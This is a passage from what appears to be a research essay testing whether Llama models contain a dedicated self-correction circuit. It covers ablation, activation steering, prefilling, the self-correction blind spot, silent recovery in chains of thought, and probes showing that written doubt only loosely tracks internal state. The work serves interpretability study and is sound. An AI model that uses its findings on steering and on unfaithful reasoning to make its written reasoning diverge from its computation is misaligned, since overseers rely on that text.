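A circuit can fail a strict test and still be far from arbitrary. The circuits for names and years, for example, reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. Passing results also call for some caution, because the researchers did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

The 26 Llama latents would clearly not count as a complete circuit, since most restarts still occur without them. We can't tell whether the set is minimal without ablating the latents individually.

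### Several circuits for one behaviour

Passing all the tests would still leave a problem if other circuits passed them too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system. Two components, A and B, each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output Y is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output every time, so removing either A or B makes no difference. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which are symmetric. An experimenter can rule out both by setting A and B directly. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the system output 1, but {B} alone would output 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} accounts for every result.

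Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available observations could in principle determine it uniquely. In this example, ablation alone doesn't identify the circuit, but a more varied set of interventions does. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible circuits.

Méloux and colleagues counted the alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of their tasks was XOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree, and is about the simplest consistency check possible. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 valid logic-gate interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also ran interchange tests on two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the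 network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. So even when a network only compares two inputs, these tests don't determine which neurons make the comparison or how.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

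These totals probably overstate the number of distinct explanations, since many of the circuits must differ by only a few connections. The networks are also very unlike language models. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of interpretations, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. The researchers accept that the problem might shrink at scale, but they think anyone who expects this should show why.

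Evidence from real language models is less direct. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters, using 100 random resamples of each dataset. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average was 0.56. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect, and in one case the overlap with a typical circuit was only 0.09. This instability could mean that several circuits are equally good, but it could also come from small samples and approximate methods, as the researchers point out.

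The same check would be easy to apply to the 38-answer search for the Llama latents. Researchers could resample the questions, shuffle the answers differently each time and compare the resulting lists. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. Two lists of 26 latents would need to share at least 24 to exceed that.

Calling a circuit "dedicated" is a claim about what a particular part of the network is for, so the existence of equally good alternatives counts against it. A component that appeared in every successful circuit would be a better candidate for the term than one that appeared in a few. Uniqueness may not matter if we only need an explanation that helps us predict or control the model. For example, someone who only wants fewer restarts can use any set of latents that reduces them.

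### Specialization as a matter of degree

It is also possible to object that the standard is too high. Few parts of a brain or a trained network do exactly one thing, and a component could reasonably count as specialized if it mostly serves one purpose. This seems right, and it suggests measuring selectivity instead of demanding all or nothing. If r is the proportional fall in restarts after an ablation and o is the average fall in related behaviours, a simple measure is

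s = (r − o)/(r + o)

In the invented table, s is 0 for set A and 1 for set B. Li and Subramani's task-specific latents would score roughly 0.3 to 0.6, while their circuits of whole heads and MLPs would score close to 0. The score depends heavily on which related behaviours the experimenter includes. For example, the Donkey Kong transistors would have scored 1 in a comparison with the other two games.

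Partial evidence can also narrow down the explanations if they predict different results. The Llama ablation makes it unlikely that the 26 latents are irrelevant to restarts. But it gives little reason to prefer a dedicated checker with a backup over general features for retracting statements, since either could produce the published numbers.

To justify calling a set of components a dedicated consistency-checking circuit, researchers would need to show that:

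1. Removing it makes restarts much rarer but has little effect on hedging, apologies without an error, changes of topic or the quality of unsteered answers. The intervals must be narrow enough to exclude a sizeable effect on each of these.
2. Removing other components, chosen for those related behaviours, has the opposite pattern.
3. Raising its activity in a sound answer causes a restart. In interchange tests, its effect depends on whether the question and answer fit together, whatever their topics, and extends to corrections or judgements that don't use the words of a restart.
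4. Identified connections bring information about the question and the answer to the comparison and pass on the result, and few restarts survive without the whole circuit.
5. Searches on new questions find largely the same components, and further interventions rule out rival circuits that pass the other tests.

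## Experiments that change the text and leave the components alone

Removing latents, raising their activity and swapping them between runs are all direct changes to the network. Researchers can also change only the input text, which tests a different explanation of the restarts.

One possible explanation for why Llama-3.3-70B stops and restarts while researchers steer it is that it detects its own abnormal activations, using a mechanism we can call an internal-state monitor. Another is that the restarts come from ordinary text prediction, which requires no such monitor. On this second account, steering matters only because it makes the model produce off-topic text, which the model processes like text from any other source. The same text should therefore prompt restarts even without steering.

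### Off-topic text without steering

McKenzie and colleagues tested this with prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer. They prefilled the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers that Llama-3.3-70B had produced under steering, then had the model continue without steering.

| Condition | Runs | Restarts | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
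| 500 characters, no steering | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| 1,100 characters, no steering | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| 1,500 characters, no steering | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| 2,000 characters, no steering | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steered throughout, no prefilled text | – | 2–3% | about 50% |

Together, the unsteered runs contain about 73 restarts in 678 responses, or 10.8 per cent. The researchers found no restarts when the model began its own answers without steering. Off-topic text can therefore prompt a restart without steering. It is unclear whether more off-topic text prompts more restarts, because the rates don't rise steadily with prefix length and the longer prefixes come from a smaller set of answers.

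The comparison with 2–3 per cent is not entirely fair. To get long prefixes, the researchers needed questions on which the steered model had stayed off topic for a long time, which excluded those on which it restarted early. The steered runs on these questions therefore restarted at a lower rate than the 7.4 per cent in the main experiment. The researchers also didn't keep separate steered counts for each prefix length, so only the overall range is available.

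The 7.4 per cent is not an ideal comparison either, because it includes answers that stayed on topic and had nothing to correct. First attempts in the main experiment averaged 26 out of 100, and most scored either very low or fairly high. If we treat the low scores as 0 and the high ones as 90, about 71 per cent of the answers went off topic, and about 10.4 per cent of those restarted. This rough estimate is very close to the 10.8 per cent without steering, so off-topic text may prompt restarts about equally often whether or not the model is steered.

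A model that restarts without steering can answer normally, and its second answer is nearly always better. If the steering continues, it disrupts the second attempt as it did the first. The 50 per cent success rate therefore reflects the steering more than the model's ability to correct itself.

The prefilling result refutes the claim that restarts require an internal-state monitor, because the unsteered model restarted with no artificial push in its activations to detect. But such a monitor could still exist. Steering might trigger it while also making "Wait" less likely by pulling the next words toward the steered topic, and the two effects could cancel out.

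Prefilling also doesn't rule out a consistency check. A computation that compares the written answer with the question is a consistency check even if all its information comes from the text, and a dedicated circuit could perform it. But prefilling doesn't establish that the model makes this comparison. Steered text is often strange in itself, and the model might restart because advice to count zaps is bizarre, whatever the question was.

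The shuffled answers used to find the 26 latents could help test whether the model restarts because the text is strange. An experimenter could ask a question about fractions and prefill the opening of a good answer about folding sheets. If the model restarted as often as it does after steered text, strangeness could not be the reason, because the prefilled text would be normal except that it answers a different question.

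Prefilling would also make the ablation easier to interpret. If removing the 26 latents reduced restarts without any steering, the fall could not be explained by weakened steering or by activations that steering had distorted. Detecting a fall from 10.8 to 8.1 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 1,800 responses per condition.

### Why the model stays on topic afterwards

Text may explain why the model stops, but steering continues after the restart and should drag the new attempt off topic too. McKenzie and colleagues asked how much of the recovery comes simply from having on-topic text to continue. They took 447 episodes in which the steered model had corrected itself, and compared the continuations in three conditions:

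| Condition, all under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| No prefix | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic prefix of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The on-topic prefix raised the score by 21.8 points and the natural correction raised it by 45.8 (both calculated from unrounded scores), so the prefix reproduced about 48 per cent of the improvement from the correction. Sensible text about probability makes similar text more likely to follow, even under steering.

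The remaining 24 points have at least three possible explanations, one of which is selection. About half of all restarts improve the answer. If the researchers kept only those episodes, the third condition contains only successes, whereas the second contains every continuation. Keeping only the better half of the prefix continuations could raise their average to as much as 60.8, if the other half all scored zero. Selection alone could therefore account for the whole gap, though nothing shows that it does.

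Another possible explanation is the rest of the text. After a natural correction, the model's input includes the failed attempt and an admission that it was a mistake, while a bare on-topic prefix includes neither. People who write "I made a mistake" usually don't repeat the mistake in the next sentence, and a model trained on their writing could learn that pattern.

The network may also counteract the steering once it has begun a correction. This explanation would be the most interesting to anyone looking for a control mechanism, but such a mechanism would still have to work from the text. A transformer carries nothing forward from earlier tokens except the tokens themselves and the activations it computed at their positions. An experimenter could therefore start a fresh steered run from the complete transcript, delete only the apology or only the failed attempt, and measure how far the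 score falls. If neither deletion lowers the score much, and unselected episodes still do better than the prefix, it becomes more plausible that the network actively resists the steering.

### Asking for restarts and training them

Several things could explain why a model continues a bad answer without explicitly restarting. It may be unable to recognize the fault or to write something better. It may be able to do both, but nothing triggers it to. Or it may correct the answer without saying so. Changing the model's instructions or training can help distinguish these explanations.

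McKenzie and colleagues added a line to each question telling the model to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off-topic. The multi-attempt rate of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, and the ESR rate from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the instruction made the model restart more often after drifting but did not prevent the drift. About 47 per cent of restarts improved the answer, compared with 51 per cent without the instruction.

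Of the six instructions, this one produced the largest average improvement across the five models, so its measured effect may be slightly inflated. But all six helped the 70B model, including "Don't get distracted!" and two that named the topic of the steering latent. Larger models generally responded more strongly.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers inferred from this pattern that "the underlying self-monitoring circuits must already be present for prompting to enhance them". They withdrew this inference in the ICML version, and it was too strong. An instruction can only draw on abilities the model has, so something in the network must let it connect off-topic text with the request to stop. But that could be the general machinery for following instructions, applied to off-topic text as it would be to any other text. Similarly, a model can write in rhyme when asked without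 having a circuit that was already checking for rhyme before the request.

The result suggests that the 70B model is limited more by failing to trigger its ability than by lacking it. In roughly a quarter of all responses, it restarted only because of the instruction. A useful further control would add the same instruction to unsteered questions. If the model then interrupted good answers too, the instruction would be encouraging it to produce the words of a restart as well as to use an ability.

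The researchers also tried to train the behaviour into a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write answers that drift to an unrelated subject, admit the mistake and start again. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into an account of Roman aqueducts. The researchers trained the 8B model only on the part from the admission onward, so that it would learn to recover without also learning to drift. They mixed these examples with ordinary good answers in nine proportions, from 10 to 90 per cent, and recalibrated the steering for each trained model.

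The restart rate rose steadily with the share of corrections in the training data, but the success rate did not. In the first version, the researchers took this as a sign that real self-monitoring may need more than imitating the behaviour. They also listed other possibilities, including that steering interferes with the second attempt regardless of how the model was trained.

The prefilling experiment makes that last possibility more plausible. Removing the steering raised the 70B model's success rate from about 50 to 95 per cent, so steering had suppressed much of its ability to correct itself. The same could be true of the trained 8B model. Prefilling its response with off-topic text and letting the model continue without steering would show whether it had learned only to say "Wait" or also to write a better answer afterwards.

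### The same mistake in the user's words

According to the rival account, a model processes errors in its own text as it would errors in anyone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests almost exactly this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, with everything else unchanged. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the inserted answer is 3. The model explained that the answer is 2 when the error came from the user, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it was in the model's own answer.

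If A_own is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer after an error in its own text, and A_user is the share after the same error in the user's text, then

blind spot = 1 − A_own/A_user

A model that corrects 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 20 per cent of its own has a blind spot of 75 per cent, which is the 60-point difference divided by A_user (80 per cent). Dividing by A_user adjusts for errors that the model could not correct even when they came from the user. Across 14 models not trained for long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent.

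The 14 models include both Llama models discussed above. The table shows how often each reached the right answer. The first two figures for the 70B model with the user's text are calculated from its published blind spots.

| Test set | 70B, user's text | 70B, own text | 8B, user's text | 8B, own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 99% | 54% | 80% | 14% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88% | 28% | 65% | 2% |
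| Harder mathematics (448) | 36% | 25% | 18% | 2% |

These models correct the same mistake much less often when it is in their own answer than when it is in someone else's text. The rival account is consistent with this, since the model may read both texts equally well but seldom have reason to predict that an answer will correct itself. This may also be why Llama-3.3-70B restarted in only about a tenth of the prefilled runs, even though the text was plainly off topic.

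The 8B Llama model hardly ever restarted under steering, and it has a much larger blind spot than the 70B model. On the trivial questions, it could usually correct the user but rarely itself, so at least there, it can't be missing corrections mainly because it doesn't know the right answer.

When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own text, the average blind spot fell by 89.3 per cent. Average accuracy in school mathematics rose from 18 to 80 per cent, close to the 88 per cent reached when the error was in the user's text. "But" raised it to 61 per cent and "However" to 60 per cent. The network's weights did not change, so the model must already have had the ability to correct the error and lacked only the trigger.

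However, "Wait" both suggests that something is wrong and keeps the model writing when it might otherwise have ended its answer. "But" and "However" do the same. A neutral addition such as "In other words" would keep the model writing without hinting at an error, so testing one would show how much of the blind spot is merely a tendency to stop.

Training also reduced the blind spot, by 76.0 per cent when Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 worked solutions from reasoning models, which contain many corrections. Accuracy improved on mathematical tests even though more than 98 per cent of the solutions came from non-mathematical sources, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit of correcting itself. But part of the reduction came from lower accuracy after the user's errors. On the trivial questions, this fell from 80 to 68 per cent, while accuracy after the model's own errors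 rose from 14 to 62 per cent.

In the steering study, the same 8B model had learned to restart more often, but without a higher success rate. The two results are consistent if additional attempts usually succeed when nothing pushes the model off course. Both also fit with ordinary training data. In several common collections of example answers, the median example has no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", compared with 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models.

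Tsui concludes that self-correction depends on knowledge, on whether the error is in the user's text or the model's own, and on a trigger such as "Wait". Steering activations along a direction that distinguishes the user's text from the model's changes how often models correct themselves, but "Wait" barely moves activations along that direction. This is evidence that the effect of the trigger is separate from the effect of whose text it is.

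The headline figure applies to errors that someone else planted. When models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were shown errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, now presented as the user's text, they reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. In the cases they got right, the models had clearly lacked a trigger to correct the error. In the rest, they may not have been able to solve the problem at all, so a lack of ability could be the more common obstacle for natural mistakes. Off-topic drift under steering is more like the planted errors, because Llama-3.3-70B answers the same questions well without steering.

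### Recovery without an announcement

A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied this in chains of thought, the written steps by which a model works toward an answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. A step that adds 3 apples to 5 might become one that adds 7 to 5 and gets 12.

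The model could then point out the error and correct it, follow the error to a wrong answer, or continue with the right number without mentioning the error, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. They used school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) and a set of harder reasoning tasks (BBH).

| Model | Test | Silent bypass | Explicit correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
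| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| | BBH | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| | BBH | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| | BBH | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

In school mathematics, Gemma nearly always recovered from the error, but its output explicitly mentioned a correction in only about one of every 60 recoveries. Counting only explicit corrections would therefore wrongly suggest that Gemma almost never overcomes such errors.

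Silent recovery shows that the error did not determine what followed, but it is weak evidence of a consistency check. The model could have worked out the answer again from the numbers in the question, without comparing them with the altered step or registering the error anywhere in the network.

On the harder tests, Gemma and Llama followed the error much more often, even though they had answered all of these questions correctly before. This suggests a missing trigger, but the models may also lack the ability, because a single correct answer to a hard or multiple-choice question can be partly luck. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained for long reasoning, followed errors less often than either on these tests, which agrees with Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

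In Tsui's study, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 2 per cent of the school mathematics errors that appeared to be its own. In Jia and Mu's, it recovered from about 88 per cent. Tsui gave the model a flawed solution that led to a wrong result, whereas Jia and Mu stopped right after the altered step and left the remaining steps to the model. They also kept only questions that it had previously answered correctly. How often a model recovers thus depends heavily on how far the error has already spread through the text.

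The split between silent and explicit recovery also depends on the labeller and the instructions. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the continuations, and tried four versions of its instructions on the 15,336 Gemma continuations that reached the right answer. The share classed as silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed on 97.4 per cent, but they classed 86 of the 119 that the study had counted as explicit corrections as silent. The main instructions had told the classifier to count the use of a correct number as a correction even without any comment. The table therefore probably overstates the number of explicit corrections. This choice doesn't affect the shares of wrong answers, though the human labels suggest that the share for BBH is too high.

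McKenzie and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure silent recoveries from steering. They gave a judge a second set of instructions, to rate from 0 to 10 how far a response had returned to the topic, with or without an announcement. A person then rated 40 responses without seeing the judge's scores. The responses that the judge had rated 8 or higher averaged only 3.3 in the person's ratings. Some of these had never left the topic, some were entirely in a foreign language, and some stayed mildly off topic throughout. The researchers did not use this judge for any quantitative claims.

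## Other explanations for fewer self-corrections

With the 26 latents removed, the judge found restarts in about 268 responses instead of 361. Losing a consistency check would explain the drop, but so would several changes that leave a check intact or have nothing to do with one. The latents' labels give only weak clues to which change took place, because the labels are unreliable.

### Less drift to correct

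The ablation may have weakened the steering, which would happen if some of the 26 directions overlap with the steering direction. Fewer answers would then go off topic, and the model would have less to correct. If so, first attempts should score higher. More restarts should also succeed, because the weaker steering continues through the second attempt.

Removing the chosen latents raised the average first-attempt score by only about one point, and removing random latents raised it by nearly as much. If we again treat every score as either 0 or 90, the chosen ablation lowered the share of off-topic answers from 70.8 to 69.6 per cent. If the chance of a restart after each off-topic answer had stayed the same, the multi-attempt rate would have fallen from 7.4 to 7.3 per cent, but it fell to 5.5. Even the small rise in the score could be chance, because the scores vary so much that the difference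 has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

The success rate of restarts also counts against weaker steering as the explanation. When McKenzie and colleagues varied the steering strength, the share of restarts that improved the answer reached 83 per cent at one standard deviation below the calibrated threshold. The ablation left this share at about 51 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the 83 per cent is based on at most about six restarts.

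Weaker drift is therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall in self-corrections. Drift could still matter if the ablation changed what kind of drift occurs without changing the score. For example, an answer that mentions probability between instructions to count zaps may score 0, the same as an answer that never mentions probability, but the model may be less likely to restart after it. An experimenter can rule this out by giving the intact and ablated models the same off-topic text to continue.

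### Missing words

The network may still detect that the answer has gone wrong but be less likely to write "Wait, I made a mistake". Several labels fit this explanation, including "Expressions of dismay or realizing…", "The assistant needs to correct or…" and "Sarcastic backtracking after provocative…".

All three belong to the group of eight latents that were more active on on-topic text. This would be odd if they detected bad answers, but not if they help write corrections. The search compared matched and shuffled answers, neither of which contained corrections, so latents that help write corrections should be about equally active in both. These three nearly were, with d between −0.01 and −0.17. Removing the group of eight cut restarts on new questions from 23 to 11. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these latents may have "an inhibitory or gating role". If they inhibited restarts, removing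 them should have made restarts more frequent, so a gating role fits better. A latent that promotes the words of a correction would act as a gate.

Tsui's experiments with "Wait" suggest a way to test this. Adding that word after an error led models to make corrections they rarely started on their own. An experimenter could add "Wait" to the same off-topic text in the intact and the ablated model. If the ablation had only made the opening words of a correction less likely, both models should correct the answer equally often. If it had damaged a check, the ablated model should more often keep writing about body positions. Because "Wait" itself hints at an error, the experimenter would also have to add it to good answers, which a model with a working check should mostly confirm.

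### An earlier end

If the ablation made Llama's responses shorter, some would end before Llama would have restarted its answer.

The effect on length would have to be large. Suppose that a restart has the same small probability h after every sentence, and that a response has n sentences. The chance of at least one restart is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

With 20 sentences and an h of 0.38 per cent, P is 7.4 per cent. For P to fall to 5.5 per cent with the same h, the response would have to be roughly a quarter shorter, or about 15 sentences.

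Two labels, "End of message token in chat format" and "Assistant response needs termination…", are about endings. But if these latents make the model more likely to stop, removing them should lengthen responses and give the model more chances to restart. They were also almost inactive on off-topic text, so setting them to zero there changes very little. The latents labeled as transitions between list items and paragraph breaks are better candidates for explaining the drop in self-corrections, since they might make the model more likely to continue.

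McKenzie and colleagues don't report response lengths, but anyone with the saved responses could calculate the number of restarts per sentence. If that rate is the same with and without the ablation, the ablated model restarted fewer times only because its responses were shorter.

### A general reluctance to take things back

Restarting may be an extreme form of something the model does all the time, such as hedging, qualifying a claim or reconsidering a phrase. Latents that promote this behavior would make restarts more likely after any text, good or bad. Two latents have labels that fit this explanation, "Hesitation and uncertainty markers in…" and "The assistant needs to express…", which goes on to mention uncertainty. Both were more active on off-topic text, with d of 0.41 and 0.45.

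This may explain why removing either part of the set reduced restarts. The 18 latents include those labelled for hesitation and uncertainty, and the 8 include those labelled for mistakes and corrections. If all of these increase the model's general tendency to revise its output, removing either part could reduce restarts even if neither contains a detector. This idea comes from reading unreliable labels after the result was known, so it needs its own test.

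A test of these other explanations should not require the model to find an error. For example, the experimenter could ask an unsteered model to write two good sentences, break off with an apology and begin again. A model that has lost only its consistency check should do this as often as before, while one that has become reluctant to revise itself, or can no longer produce the words for a restart, should do it less often. Hedging in answers to uncertain factual questions would then help to distinguish reluctance from lost wording, because hedges rarely use the words of a restart.

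### Restarts along a single direction

Research on reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, makes a general tendency of this kind more plausible. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) examined 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o to identify behaviours to steer. The reasoning models, unlike the others, often expressed uncertainty about their approach and backtracked to revise earlier steps. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) sorted reflection into three levels and found that steering between them could strengthen or inhibit reflection.

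Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined what such a direction represents. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek finetuned from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. To compute the direction, they averaged the residual stream at layer 10 over positions 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked, then subtracted the average over comparable positions in all the reasoning. They computed a second direction the same way from the base model's activations on the same text, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

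Adding either direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding them to the base model did not. Ward and colleagues also multiplied the base model's direction by the matrix that converts the residual stream into word scores, and found that the direction did not directly raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were less effective at causing backtracking.

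However, the layer-10 direction was a poor indicator of when the model would backtrack. It was present throughout ordinary reasoning, and the model sometimes backtracked without it or continued when it was present. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several cues that together trigger backtracking. It therefore helps cause restarts without indicating that anything has gone wrong, and the 26 Llama latents could do the same. Multiplying these latents by the word-score matrix would be an easy first test of whether they promote words such as "wait", but a negative result would not rule out an effect through later layers.

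Tsui increased corrections by steering along a different direction, which distinguishes the user's text from the model's own. He changed the residual stream at one layer, only at the last token of the error. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the models reached the right answer more often as the steering strength rose from 1 to 3, while a random direction of the same length generally had little effect. At a strength of 5, the Llama model's accuracy on trivial questions fell from 49 to 27 per cent. An intervention can therefore change how often a model corrects an error by changing how it represents the source of the text, without adding or removing a check.

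It is also possible to turn reflection down. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, subtracted the average activation in non-reflective passages from the average in reflective ones. This difference also contains signals from ordinary reasoning, so they removed the part that points along the average of all the activations, and used a statistical method (principal component analysis) to reduce noise. If d is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, their intervention is

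h′ = h − (1 − α)(h·d) d

α is the fraction of the stream's component along d that is kept. At α = 0.7, which removes 30 per cent of the component, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 21.8 per cent fewer thinking tokens on 500 mathematical problems, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Removing the whole component (α = 0) reduced thinking tokens by 26.5 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points.

They tested variants of the method on 198 graduate-level science questions:

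| Change to the model | Thinking tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,250 | 70.7% |
| 30% of the cleaned direction removed | 5,737 | 70.7% |
| Same, but with the shared part left in the direction | 4,104 | 67.2% |
| Fixed push along the cleaned direction instead of removal | 9,268 | 69.2% |

The uncleaned direction saved twice as many tokens but seemed to remove some useful reasoning too. Accuracy fell by only seven questions, which could be chance. Still, the result illustrates how contrasting two sets of text, as the search for the Llama latents also did, can pick up more than the behaviour of interest. Hu and colleagues measured how long the reasoning was, not how many errors the model caught, so their experiment doesn't show that they had isolated a check either.

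### Disruption from these latents in particular

Removing the 26 latents might reduce self-corrections because it disturbs the later layers in an unusual way, whatever the latents represent. Disturbances can change how often a model restarts. When Ward and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream, their reasoning model wrote "wait" more often, apparently in coherent text. Hu and colleagues found that removing part of a direction shortened the reasoning, whereas a fixed push meant to suppress reflection lengthened it by 28 per cent. They also found that, for 43 of the 44 layers they tested, a change at that layer alone had usually grown by the end of the network.

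Random ablation did not reduce restarts in Llama, so this explanation can only be right if removing the chosen latents is unusually disruptive. Removing them might change the residual stream more than random ablation does. The control proposed earlier, which uses random vectors of equal length, would test this.

The direction of a disturbance can also make it damaging. To test for this, the experimenter could measure how well the ablated model predicts human-written text, including transcripts in which speakers correct themselves. General disruption should worsen its predictions in most sentences. If they worsened only where a speaker retracts something, the latents would more likely be involved in the language of corrections.

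### Corrections that the judge misses

Suppose the ablated model stopped describing body positions and continued with "In mathematics, however, probability means…". It would have corrected itself, but the judge counts a new attempt only when the model announces a restart, so it would count one attempt.

Unannounced recoveries would also raise the first-attempt score, because the good ending would count as part of the first attempt. If all 93 missing restarts had turned into unannounced recoveries that scored 50 instead of 0, the average would have risen by about 0.95 points. It actually rose by 1.1 points, which is close to that, but random ablation raised it by 0.8 points without any missing restarts. The average score therefore can't show whether unannounced recoveries replaced announced ones.

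The broader judge that McKenzie and colleagues tried is too unreliable to settle the matter. Human readers who don't know which responses come from the ablated model could instead mark where each response returns to the question. With ordinary steered runs, they would have to read thousands of responses to detect a difference of two percentage points.

### Whether reflection changes answers

Restarts are a useful measure of checking only if they depend on whether the answer is wrong. In reasoning models, most of the text that looks like checking does not change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematical problems from each of eight reasoning models. They used a language model to find every point where a solution reached a candidate final answer, and human reviewers accepted 94 per cent of a sample of 426 such points. They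 counted all the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection.

More than 90 per cent of reflections ended with the same answer, right or wrong. Usually, fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to the right one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes similar passages, in which a model keeps reflecting after giving the correct answer.

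A reflection that confirms an answer may still be a real check. If 90 per cent of first answers are right, even a perfect checker would leave at least 90 per cent of them unchanged. The repeated wrong answers are more informative. On the two hardest problem sets, the models' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80 per cent, so they had many errors to correct, but they seldom corrected them. Kang and colleagues also count only changes made after a complete answer. If a model abandons a calculation halfway through, as Llama abandons its description of body positions, they treat that as part of the first try.

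Training on reflections didn't teach much correction either. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions with either one or six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on solutions with six answers improved final accuracy by about 4.05 points on average, of which 3.75 came from first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. This resembles the result for Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to restart more often without succeeding more often.

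Other evidence links the doubts a model expresses to its internal state. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which multiple-choice answer DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization made up 2.0 per cent of these responses and 4.5 per cent of the others. The model therefore expressed doubt about twice as often when its answer was less settled internally. This association is real but weaker than the abstract's statement that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

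The timing was less consistent. On general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's prediction as it did elsewhere. The pattern did not hold for harder science questions, and in GPT-OSS, another reasoning model, written doubts tended to come before the change. The results also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers included. A written self-correction may therefore follow an internal change, precede it or occur without one, so a study of checking needs a measure other than the model's text.

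### The missing test

The most informative experiment would combine the ablation with prefilling. Llama-3.3-70B would continue the same off-topic text without steering, once with the 26 latents intact and once with them ablated, so every response would start with something to correct. The ablation would have to cover the prefilled text as well as the continuation, because later tokens could otherwise use information that the intact network had stored at earlier positions.

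The experimenter would count announced restarts and also measure detection separately. One way is to interrupt the text and ask whether the answer so far addresses the question, then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The material should include good answers, steered off-topic answers and fluent answers to other questions. Let H be the share of mismatched answers that the model correctly calls off topic, and F the share of good answers that it wrongly calls off topic. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, measures how well an observer distinguishes the two kinds as

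d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose that the intact model has an H of 90 per cent and an F of 10 per cent, which gives a d′ of 2.6. If the ablation changed these to 70 and 30 per cent, d′ would fall to 1.0, as we would expect from a damaged check. If it changed them to 70 and 2 per cent, d′ would still be 2.6. The model would then distinguish good answers from bad ones as well as before but be more reluctant to object.

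| Explanation | Announced restarts after the same text | Verdict on whether the answer fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lost check | Fewer | Less accurate |
| Less drift | No change | No change |
| Missing words | Fewer, until the experimenter adds "Wait" | No change |
| Earlier end | Fewer, but as many per sentence | No change |
| General reluctance | Fewer | Fewer objections to good and bad answers alike |
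| Disruption | Fewer, also after random changes of equal size | Less accurate, as on unrelated questions |
| Judge misses corrections | Fewer, but as many returns to the topic | No change |

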